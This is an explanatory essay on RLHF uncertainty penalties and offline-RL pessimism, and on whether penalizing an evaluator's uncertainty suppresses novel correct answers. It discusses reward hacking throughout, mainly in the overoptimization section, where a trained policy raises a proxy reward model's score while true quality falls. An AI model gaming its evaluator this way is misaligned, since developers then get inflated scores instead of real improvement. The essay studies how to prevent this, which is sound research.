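# Does penalizing an evaluator's uncertainty cost a model its novel correct answers?

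## Why training discourages answers the evaluator is unsure about

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further against an evaluator, which can be a reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a program that checks answers. A reward model learns to score answers from comparisons made by people or AI systems, and its scores can be wrong. One remedy is an uncertainty penalty, which subtracts from each answer's score an amount proportional to the evaluator's uncertainty. This guards against answers that score well only because the evaluator has little data about them, but it can also lower the score of an answer that is unfamiliar and correct.

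In a counting problem from an American school competition, a child has two red cubes, three blue and four green, and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? One solution is to count the towers separately for each color of the left-out cube, then add 280, 420 and 560 to get 1,260. Another uses the fact that every eight-cube tower extends in exactly one way to an arrangement of all nine cubes, so the count is 9!/(2!3!4!), again 1,260. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the problem as an example of two strategies that reach the same answer. Suppose a reward model's training data contain hundreds of solutions by cases and almost none by the one-line argument. Its score for the casework is then based on many comparisons, while its score for the one-line argument is a guess from loosely similar text.

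### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers written by people, and the result usually serves as the reference model, π_ref. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The survey reproduces one such pair, for a question about who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that political positions change, and the rater prefers the second answer.

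From many such pairs the developers fit a reward model, often a pretrained language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to preferences:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

When two answers are compared, equal scores give each an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a score can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers.

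The last stage adjusts the policy, the model in training, to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probability that the policy gives an answer and the probability that the reference model gives it. It is zero when the two models behave identically. This KL penalty, with strength β, charges for any departure from π_ref, whether or not the reward model has good data there. An uncertainty penalty, with strength λ, charges for the reward model's lack of confidence. Many training runs could carry both, and they are easy to confuse in their effects.

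Some developers skip the last stage and use best-of-N instead. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines this as drawing N answers independently from the reference model, scoring each with the reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, but like the stage it replaces, it favors whatever the reward model scores highly.

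The one-line solution to the cube problem can become less common in this procedure even without an uncertainty penalty. If π_ref seldom writes it, raters seldom see it, and policy optimization seldom samples it. Its wording may also lower its score. *reWordBench* (2025) measured how often reward models still rank answers correctly after the form of the input changes. Accuracy dropped sharply even under natural changes such as paraphrase, and under more adversarial changes it fell below random guessing in many cases. A developer who sees unusual answers disappear therefore cannot assume that the penalty removed them.

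### Reward hacking

The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which training raises the evaluator's score without raising the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of runs they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

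Both scores rose at first, but past a certain distance from the starting model the gold score fell while the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Under best-of-N, the gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

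The argument for uncertainty penalties rests mostly on Gao and colleagues' explanation of why the gold score falls. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, strong selection would partly favor noise, but the gold score would still rise. They expected the main cause of the fall to be that optimization moves the policy's answers outside the region on which the proxy trained. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might reward length without limit. If they are right, the proxy's score goes wrong where it had little training data, so it makes sense to lower the score there, but novel correct answers are often there too. However, their explanation was an interpretation of the curves. The gold model was also a learned stand-in, so the experiment could not capture any gap between the labels and what people actually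 want.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Huang and colleagues used exact answers instead of a gold model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they found that best-of-N first raised accuracy and then lowered it as N grew.

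Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-N must eventually degrade in this way in some cases, and that every selection method depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the reference model π_ref gives to the good answers. If π_ref produces a correct answer once in 10,000 tries, a reward model can misjudge that answer by a full point on a scale from 0 to 1 and still have a root-mean-square error of only 0.01 over π_ref's answers. Good average accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the reward model scores such an answer correctly. In their worst case, the loss in true reward is at least a quarter of the error multiplied by the square root of the coverage coefficient (here 10,000), which comes to 0.25.

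More comparisons appear to push back the downturn only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that score by about 41 percent. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model and used no human labels, so the law still needs to be tested in actual policy training.

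The proof uses a simplified model in which each answer's quality is independent of every other's. Comparing some answers therefore gives no information about any others, and the best estimate for an answer nobody has compared is the average. A real reward model does better when it generalizes. For example, it may recognize sound counting in an argument that wasn't in its training data. Whether a penalty loses many new correct answers depends largely on how well the reward model generalizes and whether the uncertainty estimate reflects that.

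### Missing data and disagreement among raters

An evaluator can be unsure because it has too little data, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. It can also be unsure because the judgments themselves vary, which is called aleatoric uncertainty and remains however many judgments are collected. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin. More training data would not let a model predict heads with more than 50 percent confidence.

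Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can produce the same average estimate. Suppose ten reward models, trained on the same comparisons from different random starts, each estimate the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The average is 50 percent if all ten estimate 50 percent, and also if five estimate 90 percent and five estimate 10 percent. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, describes the standard way to separate the two. The total variance of the label equals the variance of the models' estimates (epistemic) plus the average of the label variances implied by each estimate (aleatoric). The total is 0.25 in both cases. All of it is aleatoric when the models agree, but when they split, 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric, so labels on A and B would remove most of the uncertainty.

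Raters often disagree for reasons other than noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most of the disagreements they studied to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style. A clearer prompt can reduce some of this disagreement, and a model of who is rating can account for some of it, but more labels of the same kind will only measure the split more precisely. For that reason *AERO* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to send for labeling, is designed to filter out ambiguity that would persist under any one fixed model.

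Not all penalties separate missing data from rater disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers scores for both, combining disagreement among the learner's value estimates with disagreement among annotators. The penalty an unusual solution gets for missing data shrinks as raters label more solutions of that type, but a penalty for disagreement remains, so a correct proof in a style that divides raters keeps getting a lower score. An evaluator can also be wrong without any visible uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the variance term is useful only if it tracks real lack of knowledge.

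### Pessimism and optimism

Pessimism means choosing by a low estimate of an answer's value, which falls further as the evaluator's uncertainty grows. Optimism means choosing by a high estimate, so that unknown answers get tried. Suppose the reward model gives the casework solution 0.80, plus or minus 0.05, and the one-line solution 0.85, plus or minus 0.30. A pessimist compares 0.75 with 0.55 and picks the casework. An optimist compares 0.85 with 1.15 and picks the one-line argument. The two rules use the same measurements and differ only in whether they subtract or add the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive this symmetry in general for symmetric reward distributions.

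The advice about which sign to use comes from reinforcement learning and depends on what happens after a mistake. A learner with a fixed dataset that overrates an answer will keep choosing it, because it gets no new evidence to correct the score. Steier (2025) argues in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner cannot improve the coverage of its data, so it has to protect itself through pessimism. A learner that can gather data creates coverage by exploring. If it overrates an answer, it tries the answer, observes the result and lowers its estimate. Underrating does more lasting harm in that setting, because the learner can't find out that an answer is good without trying it.

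In ordinary RLHF, the policy writes new answers throughout training, but the comparisons used to train the reward model stay fixed. A new answer therefore provides no new information about its true reward, so ordinary RLHF is mostly not a case of exploration. Periodic relabeling would supply that information. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to calculate the effect of splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. Assuming that the curve's constants hold from round to round, this would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. To make the best use of raters' time, one rule that Liu and colleagues describe sends them the comparison whose score difference has the largest variance, which involves the kind of answer that a pessimistic policy avoids.

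### What counts as a loss

The question can now take an exact form. Fix the prompts, the reference model, the evaluator and its data, the KL strength β and the amount of training. Let π_λ be the policy that results from uncertainty penalty λ, and let A(x) be the set of correct answers to prompt x that π_ref gives with probability below some small threshold. The quantity of interest is

M(λ) = E_x [ Σ_{y ∈ A(x)} π_λ(y | x) ]

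the share of the policy's output that consists of novel correct answers. Does M(λ) fall below M(0), and by how much for a given reduction in reward hacking? A fall in M does not always lower the true reward. On the cube problem a policy that always uses casework still scores full marks. The cost in correctness arises on prompts where the familiar answers are wrong.

For this question, whether an answer counts as correct must not depend on how familiar it is. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) told the experts who graded their university-level proofs to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution. The AI judges in the same study were too generous overall. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of proofs, while the human graders passed 67.7 percent. This kind of error is why a developer would want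 to penalize an evaluator's uncertainty.

The word "answer" also needs a careful definition, because almost any long text has a tiny probability under π_ref, and rewording a solution by casework doesn't change its method. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a language model to group solutions by their main idea, ignoring notation and length, and gives more learning signal to correct ideas that come up rarely. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures how surprising a solution's least expected tokens are under the frozen reference model, and counts the surprise only when a checker confirms the answer. This excludes wrong answers that are merely odd, but an odd phrasing of a standard correct solution could still score well.

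When raters compare the reference model's own samples, the reward model tends to be more uncertain about answers that are rare under π_ref. Rare answers need not be more uncertain when the comparisons come from elsewhere, or when the reward model generalizes well to a route that the reference model seldom takes. An uncertainty penalty lowers M only to the extent that the reward model is more uncertain about novel correct answers than about the answers competing with them.

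Blandness, low diversity and the loss of novel correct answers are different outcomes, though people who worry about cautious training often call all three blandness. A bland model writes generic answers that are safe in content and style. A model with low diversity gives much the same answer each time it receives a prompt. A model that has lost novel correct answers no longer finds right solutions that were rare to begin with. A model that always gave the one-line cube argument would have no diversity on that prompt but would have kept the novel answer. A model that produced fifty different wrong counts would be diverse but useless. A solution written in dull textbook prose can still contain a new idea.

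Yang and colleagues found high accuracy, a narrow range of strategies and some real novelty together in four models from early 2026. When asked only to solve 80 competition problems, the models got between 95 and 100 percent right. When asked for as many strategies as possible, they each produced between 110 and 184 distinct valid ones, compared with 217 in a reference set drawn from human solutions. On a subset of 20 problems, three runs of the strongest model recovered only 39 of the 55 human strategies, yet the four models together also found 50 valid strategies that the human set lacked. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since the reference set pools the work of many solvers, and "novel" in this study means missing from that set, not rare under a reference model. Still, the results suggest that a low diversity score cannot by itself show that a model has stopped finding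 new correct answers.

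## When pessimism picks the worse answer in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner chooses how to act using a fixed set of past data, such as health records or driving logs, and cannot experiment. Much of the theory behind uncertainty penalties and the clearest cases of pessimism picking the worse option come from this field. The simplest version is a bandit problem, a single choice among k options, each of which gives a random reward. Answering one prompt is roughly a bandit problem in which each option is a possible answer.

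### Choosing by a lower bound

Suppose the records contain n trials of an option. Its lower confidence bound is its average reward minus a half-width that shrinks as n grows. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use the half-width

√(2 ln(k/δ) / n)

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the k intervals misses its option's true mean. The formula assumes that true means lie between 0 and 1 and that single rewards are no noisier than a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A pessimistic learner takes the option with the highest lower bound.

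Suppose δ = 0.1, a familiar option has averaged 0.60 over 400 trials, and a novel one has averaged 0.85 over 25.

| Option | Trials | Average | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 400 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Novel | 25 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.34 |

The pessimist takes the familiar option. Suppose that option's true mean is 0.60. If the novel option's true mean is 0.80, pessimism loses 0.20, and if it is 0.45, pessimism saves 0.15. If those were the only two possibilities, the novel option would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of 0.80 was above 3/7, or about 43 percent. The pessimist chooses by the lower bound, which doesn't account for that chance.

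Small changes would flip the choice. Another 19 trials of the novel option with the same average would raise its lower bound just above the familiar option's. A tighter interval would also flip the choice, with no new trials. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from the true mean, allows intervals half as wide. The lower bounds become 0.54 for the familiar option and 0.61 for the novel one, so the pessimist picks the novel option. Some of the loss in this example therefore comes from an interval that is wider than necessary. No such formula exists for a language model's evaluator, so the right width is harder to find.

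### Why the highest average is a poor guide

Without the penalty, a learner that takes the option with the highest average can choose badly almost every time. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give an example in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. One option pays off 99 percent of the time, and the records contain 10,000 trials of it. Another 999 options each pay off 1 percent of the time, and the records contain one trial of each. The chance that at least one of the 999 paid off on its only trial is above 99.99 percent. An option that did has a perfect average, so the learner picks it over the far better one. A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake because one lucky trial leaves a very wide interval.

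Buckman and colleagues explain the failure by an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Let f(x) be an option's true value, f̂(x) its estimated value, and x* the best option. A learner who picks the highest estimate loses at most

min over x of [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The first term is small if at least one good option's estimate isn't much too low. The second is small only if no option's estimate is much too high. Overrating one option in a thousand can therefore ruin the choice, while underrating does harm only when it affects every good option. An uncertainty penalty can underrate every good option when a prompt's correct answers are all novel.

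Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the same problem spurious correlation. Each option's average is right in expectation, but the learner uses the same data to estimate the options and to choose among them, so it tends to choose one whose average happened to come out high. Options with few trials are the most prone to this because their averages vary most by chance.

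For a single choice, the guarantee behind pessimism has a three-step proof that Xiao and colleagues regard as folklore. Suppose every interval contains its option's true mean. The chosen option's true value is then at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best option's, because a pessimist picks the option with the highest lower bound. The best option's lower bound is below its true value by at most the width of its interval. The loss is therefore at most that width, however little data there is on the other options.

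Pessimism protects a learner well when the best answer is already familiar, but its theoretical guarantee is very weak when the best answer is novel. In the two-option example, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the familiar option is best, but only to 0.98 if the novel option is best.

### Pessimism over a sequence of actions

Many offline problems involve a series of actions, and an action's value includes the rewards that follow from it. Jin and colleagues' method, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step. At each step, it uses the records to estimate each action's reward plus the value of the situation the action leads to. It then subtracts a penalty Γ, limits the result to the range of possible values, and keeps the action with the highest score.

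The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimation error for all situations and actions at once. Jin and colleagues proved that the loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. This is the single-choice guarantee added up over steps. They also proved that when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The guarantee and this limit differ by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Steier notes that a policy trained this way avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value of those regions might be high.

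Neural networks don't come with trial counts, so it is hard to compute Γ for them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating uncertainty. A Q-value is the total reward that a learner expects from taking an action and then following its policy. Besides the usual error term, their training objective contains

α · (average Q-value of the actions the policy favors − average Q-value of the actions in the records)

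Minimizing this lowers the values of actions that the policy favors and raises the values of recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that with the lowering part alone and a large enough α, each Q-value is a lower bound on its true value, for actions that the recorded policy sometimes takes. With both parts, only the policy's average value is guaranteed to be a lower bound, and single Q-values can still be too high. They also proved that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the recorded policy by no more than a margin that shrinks as the records grow.

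The proof of that result shows how the method treats rare actions. It is equivalent to maximizing the return estimated from the records, minus a charge proportional to

D = Σ π(a) · (π(a) / π_b(a) − 1)

where the sum runs over actions a, π is the learned policy and π_b is the policy that produced the records. Suppose there are two actions and the recorded policy took one of them 1 percent of the time. Copying the recorded policy gives D = 0, but taking the rare action half the time gives D ≈ 24. For a given α, the charge is the same whether that 1 percent amounts to ten trials or ten thousand. More data does reduce the α needed for the lower bound, but someone has to reduce it. Otherwise a rare action that the records show to be good pays as much as one they barely cover.

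Buckman and colleagues call methods of this kind proximal, because they penalize a policy for moving away from the recorded one. They proved that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that treats every action as maximally uncertain. A penalty based on real uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, but a proximal penalty can keep a learner from the best policy even with unlimited data. In their grid-world experiments, the uncertainty-based penalty beat the proximal one, plain imitation of the records, and no penalty. With neural networks they tested only the proximal kind, because they had no usable uncertainty estimate. On Freeway, one of the four small video games they tested, the penalized learner barely improved on imitation, although an unpenalized learner came close to the best possible score when the records contained a moderate amount of random play.

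Conservative Q-learning nevertheless worked much better than earlier methods, especially when the records came from a mix of policies. On a simulated hopping robot with a mix of random and expert records, Kumar and colleagues report a normalized score of 110.5, compared with 11.1 for the best earlier method. With 1 percent of the recorded play from the Atari game Q*bert, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012 and the next best method scored 384. The gains were small when all the records came from a single policy.

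Three of the method's four designers also co-wrote *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review by Levine, Kumar, Tucker and Fu. The review says that the lowering part alone is too conservative and that the raising part substantially reduces the underestimation. On small datasets, however, the method can still undervalue actions with few records. The review suggests that "excessive pessimism may be one of the bigger issues" limiting results on the benchmarks of the time, and it leaves open how to adjust the amount of pessimism during training. It also explains why good uncertainty estimates matter more here than in exploration. Exploration only requires the set of plausible values to include the good ones, whereas an offline learner has to use the set to judge how far to trust each value.

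The proofs also cover a more careful algorithm than the one used in practice. *A Tutorial* (2025) points out that the analyzed algorithm stays within a small region that contains the true values with high probability. Practical conservative Q-learning has no such restriction, so its regularization may push its estimates far from the true values. A developer cannot assume that a penalty that works like these methods has their guarantees.

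### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues asked whether pessimism deserves its special status. They studied rules that score each option by its average plus a/√n. The rule is pessimistic when a is negative, optimistic when a is positive, and picks the option with the highest average when a = 0. They measured regret, which is the best option's true mean minus the chosen option's, averaged over the datasets that could have arisen.

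In the worst case, the three kinds of rule do about equally well. With the trial counts held fixed, even the best possible rule has a worst-case regret of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried option. Xiao and colleagues proved that every rule in the family achieves this up to logarithmic factors, as long as the adjustment is no larger than the confidence interval. In the two-option example, a pessimist does badly if the novel option is good and an optimist does badly if it is bad, but in both cases the possible loss depends on how uncertain the option's value still is after 25 trials.

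A finer test would compare each rule with the best one for the particular problem, and Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule passes it. They used two problems, each with two options, in which the better option in one problem is the worse one in the other. A rule that favors one option does very well on the problem where that option is better. As data accumulate, any single rule's loss on at least one of the problems exceeds the loss of the rule favoring the better option by a factor that grows without limit. But both losses shrink toward zero in this construction, so the factor can be enormous while the difference hardly matters. The theorem therefore does not show that choosing the wrong rule does much harm when data are plentiful.

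What separates the rules is which options the records cover. The regret bounds give these conditions:

| Rule | Does well when |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | at least one good option has many trials |
| Highest average | a good option has many trials, and so does every option worse than it |
| Optimistic | every option worse than some good option has many trials |

Pessimism therefore fails when all the well-sampled options are bad. It picks one of them because the good options have too few trials to have a high lower bound. If the records also cover every bad option well, an optimistic algorithm picks a good option instead. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of 100 options, with only a few recorded trials of the best options and many of the rest.

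For a language model, the corresponding case is a prompt that the reference model almost always gets wrong. Optimism is unlikely to help much there if the data are fixed. It works only when all the bad options can be identified from the data, and no dataset contains every wrong answer to an open-ended question. An optimistic learner would most likely choose a wrong answer that nobody has scored. To do better, it needs either new feedback or an evaluator that can recognize a good answer from its similarity to others.

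Xiao and colleagues also make a case for pessimism. Suppose m of the k options, drawn at random, have unlimited trials and the rest have one each. The probability that pessimism has a better regret bound than optimism is then at least

1 − m!(k − m)! / k!

With two options, one of them well sampled, this is one half. With ten options, five of them well sampled, it is 99.6 percent. A better bound doesn't always mean lower regret, but the simulations showed the same pattern. Pessimism and optimism each did better on half the problems with two options, and pessimism did best on nearly all problems as the number of options grew.

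This calculation assumes that good options are as likely to be well sampled as bad ones, which isn't true of answers drawn from a reference model. Most of the sampled answers are right on easy prompts, which favors pessimism even more than the calculation implies, but most are wrong on hard prompts, where losing novel correct answers reduces accuracy. Pessimism could therefore look better on average across all prompts while lowering accuracy on the hard ones.

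The second argument for pessimism, from Xiao and colleagues, divides the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, even for someone who already knows which option is best. By this measure pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For some patterns of trial counts, the ratio for optimism and for choosing the highest average grows without limit, even after allowing for that factor. But the best option's value is hard to estimate when it has few trials, so dividing by that difficulty makes large losses look small when the correct answer is novel. The argument therefore justifies pessimism for someone who wants to make full use of good answers already in the data, but is weak for someone who mainly worries about losing new ones.

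Jin and colleagues' optimality result has a similar limit, since it measures the loss against how well the records cover the best policy. Their proof that pessimism is optimal is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' proof that all three rules tie, because the two groups answered different questions. Choosing between those questions means deciding which losses matter most.

Buckman and colleagues give a more practical reason for a penalty. They argue that in most real tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and there is little data on most policies of either kind. An unpenalized learner will overrate some of them and probably pick a bad one. Free-form answers seem to fit this description, since most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones. A developer can check whether the argument applies by counting how often answers with a high score and high uncertainty turn out to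 be right. In the two-option example, the penalty would give worse results on average if the novel option had more than a 43 percent chance of being the good one.

Even when a penalty is useful, the best setting is generally somewhere between zero and full strength. In Buckman and colleagues' bound, a penalty of strength s, where s ranges from 0 to 1, multiplies the uncertainty of a good policy by 1 + s and the largest uncertainty of any policy by 1 − s. Buckman and colleagues also warn that "blind pessimism is not helpful", because subtracting the same amount from every option leaves the choice unchanged.

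### When new data arrive later

When a learner trains on fixed records first, pessimism can still do harm after it starts gathering new data that could correct it. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found that conservative Q-learning can waste much of the new data on recovering what it had already learned.

Suppose a learned policy earns 0.6 but conservative training has put its value at 0.1. When online training begins, the learner tries a poor action and earns 0.3. Because 0.3 looks better than 0.1, the policy moves toward the poor action and its performance drops. It recovers only once the new data have raised the old estimates to a realistic level. Nakamoto and colleagues call this unlearning. On a task in which a robot hand repositions a pen, the score of conservative Q-learning fell from 55 to 13 out of 100 during online training. Pessimism slowed learning here by making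 bad new actions look attractive, rather than by making the policy avoid good ones.

Their method, Cal-QL, changes one line of code in conservative Q-learning. It stops lowering a value once that value drops below the return of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. During online training on 11 simulated robot tasks, the average score rose from 42 to 71 with conservative Q-learning and from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL. Average regret over the online phase, where 1 is the worst possible, was 0.41 for conservative Q-learning and 0.22 for Cal-QL. Switching off the conservatism when online training began lowered the average score from 42 to 29.

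With diverse data, the values from conservative Q-learning were already close to the right scale, and the two methods performed about the same. With narrow data, its values were much too low, and it never recovered from the initial drop. Pessimism did the most harm where the data had the poorest coverage, which is also where the argument for using it is strongest.

### Offline learning without a penalty

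Some recent work, including *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025), removes the penalty and handles uncertainty in other ways. The paper starts with a two-option bandit whose records cover only one option, which has a true mean reward of 0.5. Several reward models trained on these records make similar predictions for that option, but their predictions for the other vary about ten times as much. With a large enough penalty on this variation, the learner always chooses the recorded option, whatever the other is worth.

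Their alternative is a Bayesian learner, which treats each trained model as a possible version of the world and maximizes its average return across all of them. In the test, it gets 100 turns and sees the reward after each. It tries the unrecorded option briefly, then settles on whichever option seems better. Because of this trial, it earns slightly less than the pessimist when the unrecorded option is worse, but it earns clearly more when that option is better.

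Ni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, NEUBAY, and tested it on 33 datasets from standard offline benchmarks. It matched the leading conservative methods overall and set new best results on seven datasets. It did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. This fits Xiao and colleagues' theory, in which pessimism works well only if at least one good option is well sampled. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulation. It plans by simulating long sequences of actions in its learned models, often 64 to 512 steps, and stops when the models' uncertainty gets too high. The long simulations help prevent the overestimated values that a penalty would otherwise control.

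*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids uncertainty penalties. It cites evidence that offline learners generalize better when their data cover more situations and actions, and suggests that pessimism may therefore harm generalization. Like NEUBAY, it considers many plausible models of the world, and it relies on its policy optimization method to keep the learner from exploiting the models' errors. These results make it hard to argue that offline learning always needs an explicit penalty, but they do not show that a developer can remove one without changing the rest of the training.

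### Which results apply to single answers

None of the experiments in this section used a language model, so applying them to prompts and answers is an inference. The inference is safest for the results about a single choice, because the policy faces a bandit problem for each prompt when an evaluator scores a whole answer once. The asymmetry between overrating and underrating still applies. So does the guarantee that the chosen option falls short of the best one by at most twice the half-width of the best one's interval, provided that the intervals are valid. The sum over steps in Jin and colleagues' theorem reduces to one term. Optimism and pessimism should also tie in the worst case under the simplification that answers are separate options with their own trial counts.

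Real answers are not separate, and this could help novel ones. In the linear version of pessimistic value iteration, the penalty is

Γ = c · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where φ is the list of features of an option, Λ sums up how thoroughly the records cover each combination of features, and c is a constant. If every option has its own feature, this is nearly c/√n, as in the bandit. If options share features, an option that nobody has tried can still have a small penalty. The penalty on the one-line solution to the cube problem could therefore be modest if the reward model has learned to recognize sound counting from other solutions. In that case, the number of trials of an answer is a poor guide to how much it will lose.

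The half-width grows slowly with the number of possible answers, k, because k enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm. Going from two answers to a million multiplies the half-width by only about 2.3. But the increase applies to every answer, and it penalizes one with 25 trials much more than one with 400. Having more possible answers therefore strengthens the case for a penalty and also puts novel answers at a greater disadvantage.

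Results that depend on sequences of steps carry over less well to evaluators that give each whole answer a single score. Conservative Q-learning mostly guards against errors that build up as a learner estimates one value from another, which doesn't happen with a single score. The unlearning that Nakamoto and colleagues found arises when a learner mixes old underestimates with new real rewards. It may not occur if the same evaluator scores all the answers to a prompt, but it could if a developer compares penalized scores from a reward model with unpenalized scores from a program that checks answers. Both results are more relevant to models that act over many steps, such as coding agents.

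The Bayesian learner's advantage in the bandit also came from having 100 turns with feedback. A model that can run its code against tests before submitting can similarly try answers and learn from the results. A model that gives one answer and gets no feedback has nothing to gain from exploring, so the Bayesian approach is just to choose the answer with the highest expected value. In the two-option example, a learner that began by treating every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely would now estimate the novel option's mean at about 0.77 and choose it. A learner that began by expecting most unfamiliar answers to be wrong would have a lower estimate, and if that expectation were strong enough, it would choose the familiar option, as the pessimist does.

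## Measuring how unsure the evaluator is

A reward model has no trial counts to show how uncertain it is, so developers need another signal of when its score may be wrong. The signal they choose largely determines how much an uncertainty penalty hurts novel correct answers. If the signal is high where the reward model makes mistakes, the penalty mostly lowers unreliable scores, and novel answers that the model scores accurately keep their rank. But a signal that is high for any unfamiliar answer causes the penalty to lower the score of every novel correct answer, including those the model scores accurately.

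An uncertainty signal also can't show whether a score is too high or too low. Suppose a reward model gives a novel correct proof 0.4 when it deserves 1.0. A signal that perfectly tracked the size of the error would be high here, so the penalty would lower a score that is already too low. A penalty therefore improves choices only if the reward model tends to overrate the answers it is unsure about. This is likely among the highest-scoring answers to a prompt, because picking the highest score favors answers that were overrated by mistake, but a developer should check it.

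### Disagreement in an ensemble

The most common signal comes from an ensemble, a set of K reward models that developers usually train on the same comparisons from different random starts. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of their scores:

u(x, y) = √( Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) )

where r̄ is the average score. If the comparisons settle what an answer is worth, all members should give it about the same score. If they don't, each member fills the gap in its own way and the scores spread out.

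Five separate reward models take five times as much computation to train and run as one. *RewardUQ* tested versions that need less computation because they share one pretrained network. One puts 20 small output heads on a frozen network, so the shared network runs only once per answer. Another trains eight sets of small extra weights throughout the network. A third trains a single model and scores each answer 20 times while randomly switching off some of its final features. Small ensembles give noisy estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a normal distribution, the typical relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of ensemble members, or 71 percent for five members. The same formula gives 32 percent for 20. Two equally uncertain answers can therefore get quite different penalties by chance.

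The scores also need a correction before they can be compared across members. Bradley–Terry training fixes only score differences, so all of a reward model's scores for a prompt can shift by any constant. If one member scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, they agree completely about the comparison, but the formula gives each answer an uncertainty of about 7. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

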